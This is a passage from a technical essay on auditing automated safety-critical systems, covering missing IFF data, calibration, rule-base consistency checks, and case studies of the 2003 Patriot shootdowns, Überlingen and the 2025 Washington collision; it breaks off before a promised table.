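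Simple rules for filling in missing IFF responses work badly. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, the most common entry in the IFF column is "answered correctly", so a program that fills blanks with the most common value labels every enemy as friendly. A program that treats every blank as "hostile" is wrong about 200 of every 201 silent aircraft. Patriot's IFF performed poorly in 2003, so designers have to expect that some friendly aircraft will appear silent.

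### Blanks in the training examples

Systems that learn rules from past records face the same problem earlier, in their training examples. Jerzy Grzymala-Busse studies it with rough sets, a method that separates what the examples establish for certain from what they show is only possible. *Handling Missing Attribute Values* (Grzymala-Busse and Grzymala-Busse) distinguishes "lost" values, which mattered but that someone erased or forgot to record, from irrelevant ones, called "do not care" conditions. *A Rough Set Approach to Data with Missing Attribute Values* (Grzymala-Busse, 2006) gives an example of irrelevant values. Some patients had negative preliminary tests, and doctors could diagnose them without the remaining tests, so those results are blank.

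The chapter applies both readings to the same eight patients:

| Patient | Temperature | Headache | Nausea | Flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | (blank) | No | Yes |
| 2 | Very high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | (blank) | No | No | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | High | (blank) | Yes | No |
| 6 | Normal | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Normal | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | (blank) | Yes | (blank) | Yes |

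If the blanks are lost values, the algorithm leaves patient 1 out whenever it looks for patients with or without a headache. If they are irrelevant, it counts patient 1 in both groups. The rules it then labels "certain" are quite different:

| Blanks read as lost | Blanks read as irrelevant |
|---|---|
| High temperature and no nausea: flu | Very high temperature and nausea: flu |
| Headache and nausea: flu | Normal temperature, no headache and nausea: no flu |
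| Normal temperature: no flu | |
| No headache: no flu | |

The rule "no headache: no flu" fits patients 3 and 7. Under the second reading, patient 1, who had flu, also counts as having no headache. This contradicts the rule, so it is removed. The four rules on the left cover six of the eight patients, and the two on the right cover three.

Rules in the longer list can contradict each other. A new patient with a high temperature, no headache and no nausea satisfies both the first rule and the last, so the answer is both flu and no flu. Patient 1 would be this case if the missing entry were "no".

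An air defence log could easily have blanks in its IFF reply column for two different reasons. In some rows the recorder dropped the reply, and in others the crew had already identified the aircraft by sight and never interrogated it. The algorithm can handle both kinds of blank in the same column, but only if someone has marked the reason for each.

Grzymala-Busse also compared error rates on seven standard data sets. Treating blanks as lost values gave lower error rates on five of them, sometimes by a wide margin. On the soybean data, the error rate was 12.4 percent, compared with 20.5 percent when blanks were treated as irrelevant. On the tumor data, it was slightly worse, at 70.5 percent compared with 68.4. No interpretation was best on every data set, and Grzymala-Busse advises choosing one for each by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing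 on the rest. That is good advice as long as values go missing in service for the same reasons as in the data. Cross-validation cannot show what happens when an enemy starts jamming, because the test examples have the same pattern of blanks as the training examples.

Another common method the chapter describes, filling a blank with the average for its class, deserves suspicion. In a version of the table with temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit, the average is 99.2 overall, 100.8 for patients with flu, and 97.6 for the others. Using the class average makes the two groups look more distinct than the measurements justify. It also requires knowing the class in advance. A developer can fill in a missing speed with the average for hostile aircraft when the training label is "hostile", but the system has no such label in service.

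### Assuming that uncertainty will vanish

ACAS X acts as if all uncertainty will vanish at the next step, because its stored costs come from a calculation that treats the true situation as always known. This assumption often does little harm. In one encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated, the system was uncertain whether its own pilot was following the advisory. The expected cost was 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for no alert and 0.055 for a climb, so it advised a descent. The simulated pilot took five seconds to react. Two seconds after the advisory, the system called for a steeper descent, because the measured vertical speed showed that the pilot had almost certainly not yet responded. The assumption was nearly true here because each new measurement of vertical speed removed most of the uncertainty.

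If measurements stop arriving, the estimates become too optimistic. In the toy grid from the first section, an aircraft that is equally likely to be one block above or one block below the intruder, with two steps left, has an expected cost of 0.1375 for waiting. Suppose the altimeter fails at that moment. One step later the aircraft are level with probability ¼ and one block apart with probability ½, and doing nothing costs

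¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25

Waiting is still the best choice, because a blind advisory would cost about 0.32. But the danger is nearly double what the system calculated.

The choice of action itself goes wrong when the system could act to find out more. Suppose an unidentified track is equally likely to be friend or enemy. The battery must decide at the last step whether to fire, and a mistake either way carries a penalty of 1. Before then, it can wait at no penalty or send an interrogation that establishes the track's identity with certainty. Interrogating carries a penalty of 0.01 because it reveals the battery's position. The approximation assumes that the identity will be known at the next step either way, so a system using it compares 0 for waiting with 0.01 for interrogating. It therefore waits until the last step and then guesses, with an expected penalty of 0.5 instead of the 0.01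 for interrogating.

Assessors should therefore list the actions that change the information the system will have, such as sending another interrogation, pointing the radar at a track or asking a controller. If the policy chooses among such actions, this approximation is unsuitable, even if it works well for climbs and descents.

### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of the tracks given a 95 percent probability of being hostile, 95 percent should be hostile. Testers check this by sorting predictions into probability bands and comparing the average predicted probability in each band with the share of tracks that proved hostile. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each.

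A low average calibration error can hide a large error on the doubtful tracks. Suppose a classifier gives 900 tracks a 99 percent probability of being hostile, and 891 of them (99 percent) are. It gives another 100 tracks a 90 percent probability, but only 60 are hostile. The expected calibration error is only 3 percentage points across all the tracks, but the gap is 30 points for the doubtful ones, where the crew most needs a reliable number.

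Calibration also depends on the traffic mix. In the IFF example, "95 percent hostile" is correct for a silent aircraft when friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, but badly wrong when friendly aircraft outnumber enemies 4,000 to one. Engineers can correct for the change using odds. The odds that a silent aircraft is an enemy are 20 to 1 in equal traffic, and dividing by 4,000 gives 1 to 200, or 0.5 percent. The correction assumes that friendly aircraft still fail to answer 5 percent of the time, a rate that jamming or a mix-up over codes would change.

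A well-calibrated classifier may still not be useful. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, a classifier that gives every track a 1 in 4,001 chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish hostile aircraft from friendly ones.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle. A classifier whose only categories are "friendly" and "hostile" has to split 100 percent probability between them, even for a weather balloon, and may assign nearly all of it to one. A common defence is a second program that measures how far an input lies from the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Developers have plenty of familiar inputs, so they can set the threshold to flag few of them, but they can measure how many unfamiliar inputs it will miss only for the kinds they thought to try.

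Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs raises many false flags when such inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, about 98 percent of its flags will be false. At one decision a second, it would raise roughly 180 false flags an hour and still miss one unfamiliar input in 20. A crew would probably stop paying attention to the flags within a day.

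When a system's output is uncertain, it can abstain and refer the decision to a person. Referral is worthwhile when it carries a smaller loss than the expected loss from a mistake. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, E the loss from firing at a friend, L the loss from letting an enemy through, and r the loss from referral. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p)E and holding fire has an expected loss of pL, so the system should refer the decision whenever p lies between r/L and 1 − r/E.

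With invented penalties of 100 for either mistake and 5 for a referral, the system refers the decision when the chance that an aircraft is hostile is between 5 and 95 percent. If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally likely beforehand, one that doesn't reply has a 95.2 percent chance of being hostile. That is just enough for the system to fire, although one in 21 such aircraft is friendly. Allowing for a 10 percent chance that the interrogator is broken lowers the figure to 87 percent, so the system refers the decision instead. The decision to fire can therefore depend on whether the designers accounted for interrogator failure.

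Test results for a system that can abstain should include both its error rate on the cases it decided and the share of cases it referred to people, because a developer can make the error rate as low as they like by having the system refer more cases. The share referred also tends to rise when conditions are worst, because jamming or a mass attack makes many tracks doubtful at once and sends them all to the same few people. In collision avoidance, there may be no time to refer a case. Giving no instruction with 20 seconds left is itself a decision, so abstaining only makes sense there if a fallback is ready to take over.

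### Missing data in the Washington collision

The Army helicopter in the January 2025 collision was not broadcasting its position. Its transponder supported ADS-B Out, but investigators found the broadcast function switched off and a time setting wrong. The Army considered the route sensitive, so the rules did not require a broadcast. The crew probably believed they were sending one anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, the transponder switched to the mode that should have started the broadcast. Homendy told the Senate that the crew had likely selected that mode to make the helicopter visible to controllers and other aircraft.

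Eight of the battalion's 25 helicopters had no recent history of broadcasting. All eight were among its 16 UH-60Ls, while all nine of its UH-60Ms had broadcast recently. If the eight gaps had been distributed at random among the 25 helicopters, the chance that all eight would be in UH-60Ls would be about one in 84. The pattern suggested a common cause, and investigators found the same wrong time setting on all eight.

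Seven of the eight helicopters had broadcast at first but stopped at various times between May and December 2023. The Army had no recurring check that would have revealed this. Outsiders had no obvious reason to investigate, because to them a helicopter with a wrong setting looks the same as one that is silent on purpose. The accident helicopter's transponder was also sending the wrong aircraft address because of a broken solder joint, which a check for missing values would not detect.

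The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was tracking the helicopter, and the airliner's TCAS was receiving replies from the helicopter's transponder. The airliner could not have used the broadcast because it lacked the equipment to receive it (ADS-B In).

The airliner's crew did not get a warning early and specific enough to act on. TCAS gave them one traffic alert, consisting only of the words "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision. The NTSB used the recorded data to simulate a cockpit display with ADS-B In. The display would have given a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", and a second at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but ground stations can rebroadcast radar positions of such aircraft, which would have supplied the missing data. No such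 display was approved for that type of airliner.

ACAS Xa would have given its traffic alert about eight seconds earlier than TCAS, even without the helicopter's broadcast. The low-altitude limits, which apply below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb, would still have blocked any instruction to climb or descend. The airliner was at about 450 feet when its traffic alert sounded. Below 400 feet in a descent, TCAS also drops the spoken part of the traffic alert.

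MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with other equipment and limits, running each version at least 100 times with different sensor errors:

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, airliner's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

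These figures assume that pilots obey every instruction within five seconds and do not act on traffic alerts. They also come from a single encounter in which an instruction was needed, so they cannot be used to estimate how many unnecessary instructions a 300-foot limit would produce on ordinary approaches. This is presumably why the NTSB asked for an evaluation before any change.

The limits began as a way to cope with missing information. Wagner (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the limits were a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger instructions to aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove much of that problem, but nobody adjusted the limits.

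Pilots may also misinterpret the lack of instructions caused by these limits. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving instructions, and only one knew. A pilot who doesn't know could think that no instruction at 450 feet means the threat is minor, when TCAS cannot give instructions at that height, however serious the danger.

### Interference with satellite navigation

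The NTSB wants ADS-B In on every aircraft that flies where ADS-B Out is required. In a February 2026 letter to lawmakers, the NTSB (2026) objected that the proposed ALERT Act, as introduced, would not achieve this. Wider use of ADS-B would give crews earlier warnings but also make them more dependent on satellite navigation, because the position an aircraft broadcasts normally comes from its GPS receiver.

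Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position and the aircraft broadcasts it as if it were correct. Both are now common hazards for airliners near the war in Ukraine and in parts of the Middle East.

Jamming affects many aircraft in the same area at once. Deleting 5 percent of position reports at random does not simulate this, because a tracking program can easily fill scattered gaps. Testers need to remove every report from a region for several minutes.

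Detecting a spoofed position requires an independent measurement. ACAS X checks ADS-B reports against transponder replies, whose travel time gives the distance without relying on satellites. A radio signal takes about 25 microseconds to reach an aircraft two nautical miles away and return, not counting the transponder's fixed delay. If the aircraft's broadcast puts it five nautical miles away, the round trip should take about 62 microseconds, and the mismatch exposes the false position. According to the NTSB's report, ACAS X can then disregard the broadcast and issue traffic alerts and instructions using only the replies.

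The simulated display that gave alerts at 59 and 35 seconds has no such protection, because it relies entirely on ADS-B data. It would have given the earliest warning over Washington, but spoofed data could make it show aircraft in the wrong place or miss a real threat.

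## Auditing the rules

A system with complete and accurate information can still make a wrong decision if its rules are faulty. People write some rule bases, and algorithms derive others from examples. Even ACAS X has hand-written rules around its optimised table, so an assessor will find rules to audit in almost any system.

An audit should check for contradictions between rules, gaps that no rule covers, redundant rules, rules that can never fire, and thresholds so broad that a rule applies to aircraft its author did not intend to cover. Even a very small rule base can contain all of these faults.

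### Five rules with five faults

Suppose an air defence battery identifies aircraft with these rules:

1. If the aircraft gives a valid IFF reply, it is friendly.
2. If it gives no valid reply and is in a civil air corridor, it is civil.
3. If it is descending towards the battery at more than 400 knots, it is hostile.
4. If it is descending towards the battery at more than 600 knots, it is hostile.
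5. If it is in a civil air corridor below 5,000 feet, it is unknown.

In this example, civil air corridors run between 10,000 and 40,000 feet.

A friendly jet that answers IFF while descending towards the battery at 450 knots satisfies rules 1 and 3, which contradict each other. Many programs resolve this conflict by applying the first rule that matches, but then the result depends on the order of the rules. In the order above, the program classifies the jet as friendly. If someone moves rule 3 to the top so that the battery reacts faster to attacks, the program classifies the jet as hostile, even though the wording of the rules hasn't changed.

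An aircraft that gives no valid reply and flies past the battery outside any corridor matches no rule. A default value determines the outcome in such gaps, and a programmer may have picked that value for unrelated reasons.

Rule 4 is redundant because anything faster than its 600-knot limit also exceeds the 400-knot limit in rule 3. This is harmless until someone edits the rules. If an engineer raises the limit in rule 3 to 700 knots to protect friendly jets, rule 4 will still label them hostile at 650 knots.

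Rule 5 can never apply because no corridor goes below 10,000 feet, so the battery has no protection against whatever the rule was meant to prevent.

The threshold in rule 3 is too broad. Its author was thinking of a missile diving at the battery's radar, and 400 knots is low enough to include any such missile, but also fighters and some airliners. An auditor can find the other four faults from the rules and definitions alone, but has to compare the rule with real aircraft to find this one.

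### Why reviewers and tests miss them

Each of the five rules looks sensible by itself, but they cause problems when combined. A reviewer can compare five rules with one another, whereas 200 rules make 19,900 pairs. If the rules use 20 yes-no conditions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, and checking one per second would take about 12 days without a break. Gaps are especially hard to spot because the reviewer sees only the rules that were written.

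People who test their own rules tend to repeat the assumptions they made when writing them. Someone who never thought of a friendly jet with a dead transponder will not write a test for one. Random tests avoid that problem but rarely reach unusual combinations. If a gap appears only when 10 of the 20 conditions have particular values, one random situation in 1,024 will reveal it, and a thousand random tests have a 38 percent chance of missing it.

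There is good evidence that careful reviewers miss such faults. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) reports that two independent teams had systematically inspected the requirements for the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. An automated check then took only a few minutes to find 17 missing cases and 57 places where the requirements allowed more than one outcome. This surprised the researchers, because the requirements document used tables designed to make such errors obvious, and most of the information needed to spot each error was in a single table.

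### How an automated check works

Let c₁, c₂, … cₙ be the conditions of the n rules. The rule base has no gaps if

c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ

is true in every possible situation. It has no contradictions if, for every two rules i and j with different answers,

cᵢ and cⱼ

is false in every possible situation. A program can test both without listing all the situations, because it can rule out large blocks of them at once. The check goes like this:

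1. Divide each measurement into ranges at the thresholds that the rules use. Here speed needs only three ranges (up to 400 knots, 400 to 600, and above 600), because the rules treat all speeds within a range alike.
2. State the facts that link conditions, such as the lowest altitude of a corridor.
3. For each pair of rules with different answers, search for a situation that satisfies both. Any hit is a contradiction.
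4. Search for a situation that satisfies no rule. Any hit is a gap.
5. For each rule, search for a situation that satisfies it. If there is none, the rule can never fire.
6. Remove each rule in turn and search for a situation in which the answer changes. If there is none, the rule is redundant.

Applied to the invented rule base, steps 3 and 4 give this picture:

| | Descending towards the battery above 400 knots | Anything else |
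|---|---|---|
| Valid IFF reply | Friendly and hostile | Friendly |
| No valid reply, in a corridor | Civil and hostile | Civil |
| No valid reply, outside corridors | Hostile | No answer |

In the middle row, an airliner on its normal descent is both civil and hostile, a contradiction that is easy to overlook when reading the list.

Step 2 matters because a program that doesn't know where the corridors are would report that rules 2 and 5 contradict each other at 3,000 feet, where no corridor exists. A few false reports are tolerable, but hundreds would make the real faults hard to find.

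None of the six steps finds the broad threshold in rule 3, because it isn't a logical error. To find it, the checker needs an independent statement of what must never happen, for example that no aircraft on the published route home may be labelled "hostile". It then searches for a situation that violates the statement. If jets on that route descend towards an airfield behind the battery at 450 knots, the search will find the case of a jet whose IFF transponder has failed.

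### What the checks found in TCAS and a weapons panel

In 1996 Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson applied completeness and consistency checks to the requirements for TCAS II, the version of TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later account of this line of work, describes the task as deciding whether large Boolean expressions (conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not") are always true. The checks found real conflicts and missing cases, but also produced many false reports, because the early tool treated each comparison between numbers as a separate yes-no condition and so could not rule out arithmetically impossible combinations.

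The weapons panel study also checked safety statements. Operators of a US military system use the panel to prepare weapons for launch by opening and closing valves and doors. A contractor had written the draft requirements, and Heitmeyer and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory considered them unusually precise. They converted the draft into tables, and the basic checks found numerous inconsistencies and a few missing cases. Nine inputs had no effect, and one output had no definition.

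The draft also listed six safety properties in plain language. One was that a vent valve on the launcher must not open unless the pressure difference between weapon and launcher is within safe limits. In the formal version, at least one of two pressure sensors must read between 7.7 and 15.3 pounds per square inch. Whether the rules guarantee this depends on 55 variables whose definitions are scattered through the document, so the researchers judged that checking it by reading would be slow and unreliable.

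To simplify the problem, they first discarded the 178 variables that could not affect the valve. They then grouped the pressure readings, which can take infinitely many values, into ranges. The rules and the safety property compared readings with only six fixed numbers, so seven ranges were enough for each sensor, or 49 combinations for the pair.

They then ran Spin, a model checker, which searches the states a system can reach from its starting state for one that violates a stated property. In less than 30 seconds, it found a sequence of five events after which the valve opened when it should have stayed shut. Because the simplified version might have caused a false alarm, the team replayed the sequence in the full specification with real numbers, raising both sensor readings from 12 to 18 pounds per square inch. The violation still occurred, and safety engineers who knew the panel confirmed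 it. One of the likelier causes was a failure of the valve's position sensor while both pressure readings were in a hazardous range.

All this took slightly more than one person-week. *SCR*, an account of the tools, puts the effort at one person-month, including building a working prototype. Either figure is small for software that could release a weapon by accident. However, the check could find violations only of the six properties that somebody had thought to write down.

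### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a US Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, lists a rule first among eight groups of contributory factors.

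Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria, so the display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

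A valid IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code in Iraq, and both failed that night:

- Mode 4, which is encrypted, worked at the battery, but the aircraft did not answer. The board's most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- Mode 1, which is unencrypted, could not help because the battery had not loaded the codes.

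The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure disabled both modes.

No check caught the IFF fault. Ground crew tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any interrogation during the mission. The crew could follow the procedure for a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure, so the procedure was no use for a fault that the cockpit did not show. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

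The battery was also poorly equipped to notice its mistake. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, US air defence systems also lacked the communication links and the means of matching one another's tracks that planners assumed they had. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

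Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and the board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of human performance in the shootdowns, gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Waiting for a better classification is a realistic safeguard when a crew has a minute, but hardly one when it has less than 10 seconds.

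The second shootdown resulted from two rules that were each reasonable. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a launch, but because the system was in automatic mode and showed a missile track, it fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile at the track's location and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

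A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic was adapted from that of Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. There is little friendly traffic at that height, and the tolerance for error in such a war would be high. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, which outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one in 2003. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

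Hawley reports that the Army had warning from a series of operational tests that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn of it in training. During a later test of revised software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. Each fault found in an audit therefore needs an owner and a deadline, and approval should depend on fixing it.

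*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) starts from the principle that serious accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. The Tornado's IFF did fail, but the classification rule worked as its designers intended. The published return procedure also worked as intended. The Tornado's crew followed it for both speed and height, but its planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. Someone with both the rule and the procedure could have checked whether an aircraft that followed the procedure but did not answer IFF could meet the missile criteria. The accident shows that it could. The check would have been hard to organise because one service's engineers held the criteria and another's planners wrote the routes.

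### Überlingen and the missing reversal

In the Überlingen collision on 1 July 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner to descend, seconds before they received a TCAS advisory to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing 757 cargo plane, also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

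TCAS could have reversed its advisories, with a climb advisory for the Boeing while the Tupolev continued down. The version in use had rules for reversals between two equipped aircraft, but if both descended together and stayed within about 100 feet of each other vertically, the reversal might come too late or not at all.

Unlike the invented rule base, TCAS had an instruction for the situation: the Boeing should keep descending, and even descend faster. A check for situations without an instruction would therefore have missed the fault. Checking a requirement about the outcome could expose it, for example that TCAS must not keep directing one aircraft to descend while the other is descending with it. Such a check has to follow both aircraft over time and allow for a crew that disobeys its instructions.

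The engineers responsible for TCAS knew about the weakness before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in much the same way, and about 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre that prevented a collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had proposed a change to the reversal logic before the Überlingen accident. The corrected standard, TCAS version 7.1, came out in 2008. European rules required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

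Some of that delay was probably unavoidable. A change to TCAS affects every encounter in which its conditions hold, and earlier corrections had caused problems elsewhere in the logic. Regulators and manufacturers then had to revise a worldwide standard and refit thousands of aircraft. But an assessor should assume that a fault found after approval may stay in service for a decade, and a person-week of checking beforehand is very little work compared with that risk.

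### What optimisation removes and what it moves

An optimised table gives exactly one answer for every situation within its range, so it cannot contain a contradiction or a gap there. The version of ACAS X in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) has about 15 million grid points and a fixed order for settling ties between actions. Whether the answer is right depends on the model and the cost function, and some of the old faults reappear in those.

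The optimiser modelled the other aircraft as having no collision avoidance system. That simplified the calculation but left out how a second ACAS X aircraft behaves. When two equipped aircraft select conflicting directions, the one with the lower transponder address has priority and the other must give way. In one simulated encounter, the second aircraft correctly gave way and began to level off. The priority aircraft's table did not account for this, and its tracker had not yet detected the change. The priority aircraft's system reversed its advisory when it should not have, then reversed back, and the aircraft passed 35 feet apart vertically. TCAS had the opposite fault over Überlingen, where it failed to reverse an advisory when it should have.

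The engineers fixed this with a hand-written rule. For 10 seconds after a conflicting message from the other aircraft, the priority aircraft may not reverse if the two are within 200 feet vertically. With the rule in place, the same encounter ended with 385 feet of separation. They added other coordination rules too, and measured the effect on 500,000 simulated encounters:

| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio |
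|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination rules | 4.9% |
| ACAS X, one aircraft must give way | 1.1% |
| ACAS X, first advisories must also be compatible | 0.59% |
| ACAS X with all its added rules | 0.33% |
| TCAS | 0.88% |

Without coordination rules written by people, the optimised logic was more than five times as risky as TCAS in these encounters. Adding the rules cut its risk by a factor of 15, which made it safer than TCAS. Optimisation still deserves much of the credit for the final result, since ACAS X also alerted about half as often as TCAS.

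The ban on reversals may have a price when a crew disobeys, as happened over Überlingen. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated that as well:

| Who ignores the advisory | TCAS | ACAS X without the ban | ACAS X with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.88% | 0.59% | 0.33% |
| The priority aircraft | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| The other aircraft | 5.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

They write that the full version did better in every scenario, but in the last row the ban seems to make the result slightly worse. The small difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction, because the ban delays a reversal that the priority aircraft may need when the other one doesn't cooperate. ACAS X was also more sensitive than TCAS to slow pilots. When one crew took seven seconds instead of five to respond to the first advisory, and was equally late with later ones, the risk ratio for ACAS X more than doubled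 but stayed below that of TCAS.

ACAS X applies these rules as extra costs that it adds during flight. Ten of the published costs are infinite, which makes them prohibitions, so an assessor can run the usual checks on them. Taken literally, the 2013 values can forbid every option at once. Suppose an aircraft with a climb advisory is descending through 950 feet when the priority aircraft sends a message that rules out climbing. Continuing the climb advisory then has an infinite cost. So does reversing to a descent, because of the altitude limit, and so does withdrawing the advisory, because of a rule against giving up after a forced reversal. The conflict would last only a second, and the finished standard may well resolve it, but an assessor would need to check.

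The finite costs need a different kind of audit. The designers chose them after several rounds of tuning, and they serve the same purpose as thresholds in a rule base. A near collision has a cost of 1, an alert 0.0025 and a reversal 0.008. If the penalty for reversing is too high, the table will keep a bad advisory in place for too long, which was the fault at Überlingen. The right penalty can't be found by a logical check, so the assessor has to vary it and see which encounters change.

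Rules derived from examples vary more. Some algorithms produce separate rules that can contradict each other or leave cases uncovered, as the flu rules did, so these rules need the full set of checks. A decision tree has neither fault because it sends every input down exactly one path. But it gives an answer even for inputs unlike any of its examples, so a gap in the examples no longer shows up as a gap in the rules.

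Learned rules can also have thresholds that are too broad. If the training examples contain only missiles faster than 900 knots and transport aircraft slower than 350, any limit between those speeds classifies every example correctly. But if the algorithm set the limit at 400 knots, it would label a returning fighter hostile, as rule 3 does.

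## Auditing the training examples and reference data

The algorithm that set its limit at 400 knots worked correctly, because none of its examples contradicted that limit. An assessor therefore has to check both the examples a system learned from and its reference data, the stored facts it uses to make decisions, such as a target database or an airspace map.

A wrong training example distorts the logic the system learns, which affects every later case that resembles the example. A wrong entry in a target database affects only the decisions that use that entry, but retraining doesn't correct it, and tests on other entries won't reveal it.

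### Where the data come from

| Source | What it offers | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radar recordings | Real traffic, including behaviour nobody would think to simulate | Rare events are missing, and so is anything the recorder's settings left out |
| Encounter models, fitted to recordings | Millions of dangerous encounters too rare to record | They reproduce the airspace and years of the recordings |
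| Simulators | Cheap examples with certain labels | Shortcuts in how pilots, sensors and weather behave |
| Expert labels | Judgement on cases that no formula settles | Slips, shared habits, and guesses that later users take for facts |
| Intelligence files | Knowledge of enemy equipment and fixed sites | Stale entries, and entries that nobody can trace to evidence |

Anyone with access to these sources can also tamper with them.

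To test an early version of ACAS X, Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters, generated others from a statistical model of US airspace, and simulated particular procedures, deliberately including pilot and controller mistakes. They also used difficult encounters adapted from tracks that predate TCAS.

The replayed encounters were biased because TCAS had alerted in all of them. Replaying them can show which of those alerts the new system would avoid, but not where it would alert and TCAS would not. Some of the recorded pilots were presumably also reacting to TCAS, so the tracks partly reflect the old system's advice. The other sources make up for some of this, and a developer's case would be much weaker with only the recordings.

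Simulated examples, by contrast, always have correct labels for the simulated world, which makes it easy to overlook any errors in the simulation itself. One simulation, for example, wrongly assumed that every pilot took exactly five seconds to respond.

### A wrong label that raises the score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, and 200 of them are labelled wrongly. The training data contain the same error, perhaps because the same people labelled both. A system that copies the error and makes 100 other mistakes agrees with the test labels 9,900 times, so it scores 99 percent, although it is right only 9,700 times. A perfect system would disagree with the 200 wrong labels and score 98 percent.

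| | Score in the test | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| System that copies the error and makes 100 other mistakes | 99% | 97% |
| Perfect system | 98% | 100% |

If the training examples and the reference data share the same wrong label in a fraction w of cases, a system that copies that label and makes other mistakes in a fraction e of cases scores 1 − e, while a system that is always correct scores 1 − w. The copying system scores higher whenever e is smaller than w, so developers who keep the candidate with the best score would discard the correct one. More training won't help, because it reduces e but does not change w.

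Wrong labels in the test data limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, the test cannot confirm an error rate of one in 10,000, however many cases it includes.

The 200 errors may also be concentrated in one type of case. Suppose that 250 of the 10,000 cases are friendly jets descending without an IFF reply, and that the labellers marked 200 of them "hostile". The system that copies the labels is right in 97 percent of all cases but wrong about at least 80 percent of these jets. This can happen without carelessness, since developers often save effort by taking labels from an older system's logs. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and a successor trained on uncorrected logs of that kind would learn the same mistake.

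### A situation the designers left out

Data can also mislead when every label is right, because some situations are missing. The ACAS X prototype's extra advisories on approaches to parallel runways came from such a gap. Kochenderfer and colleagues published the counts for simulated encounters:

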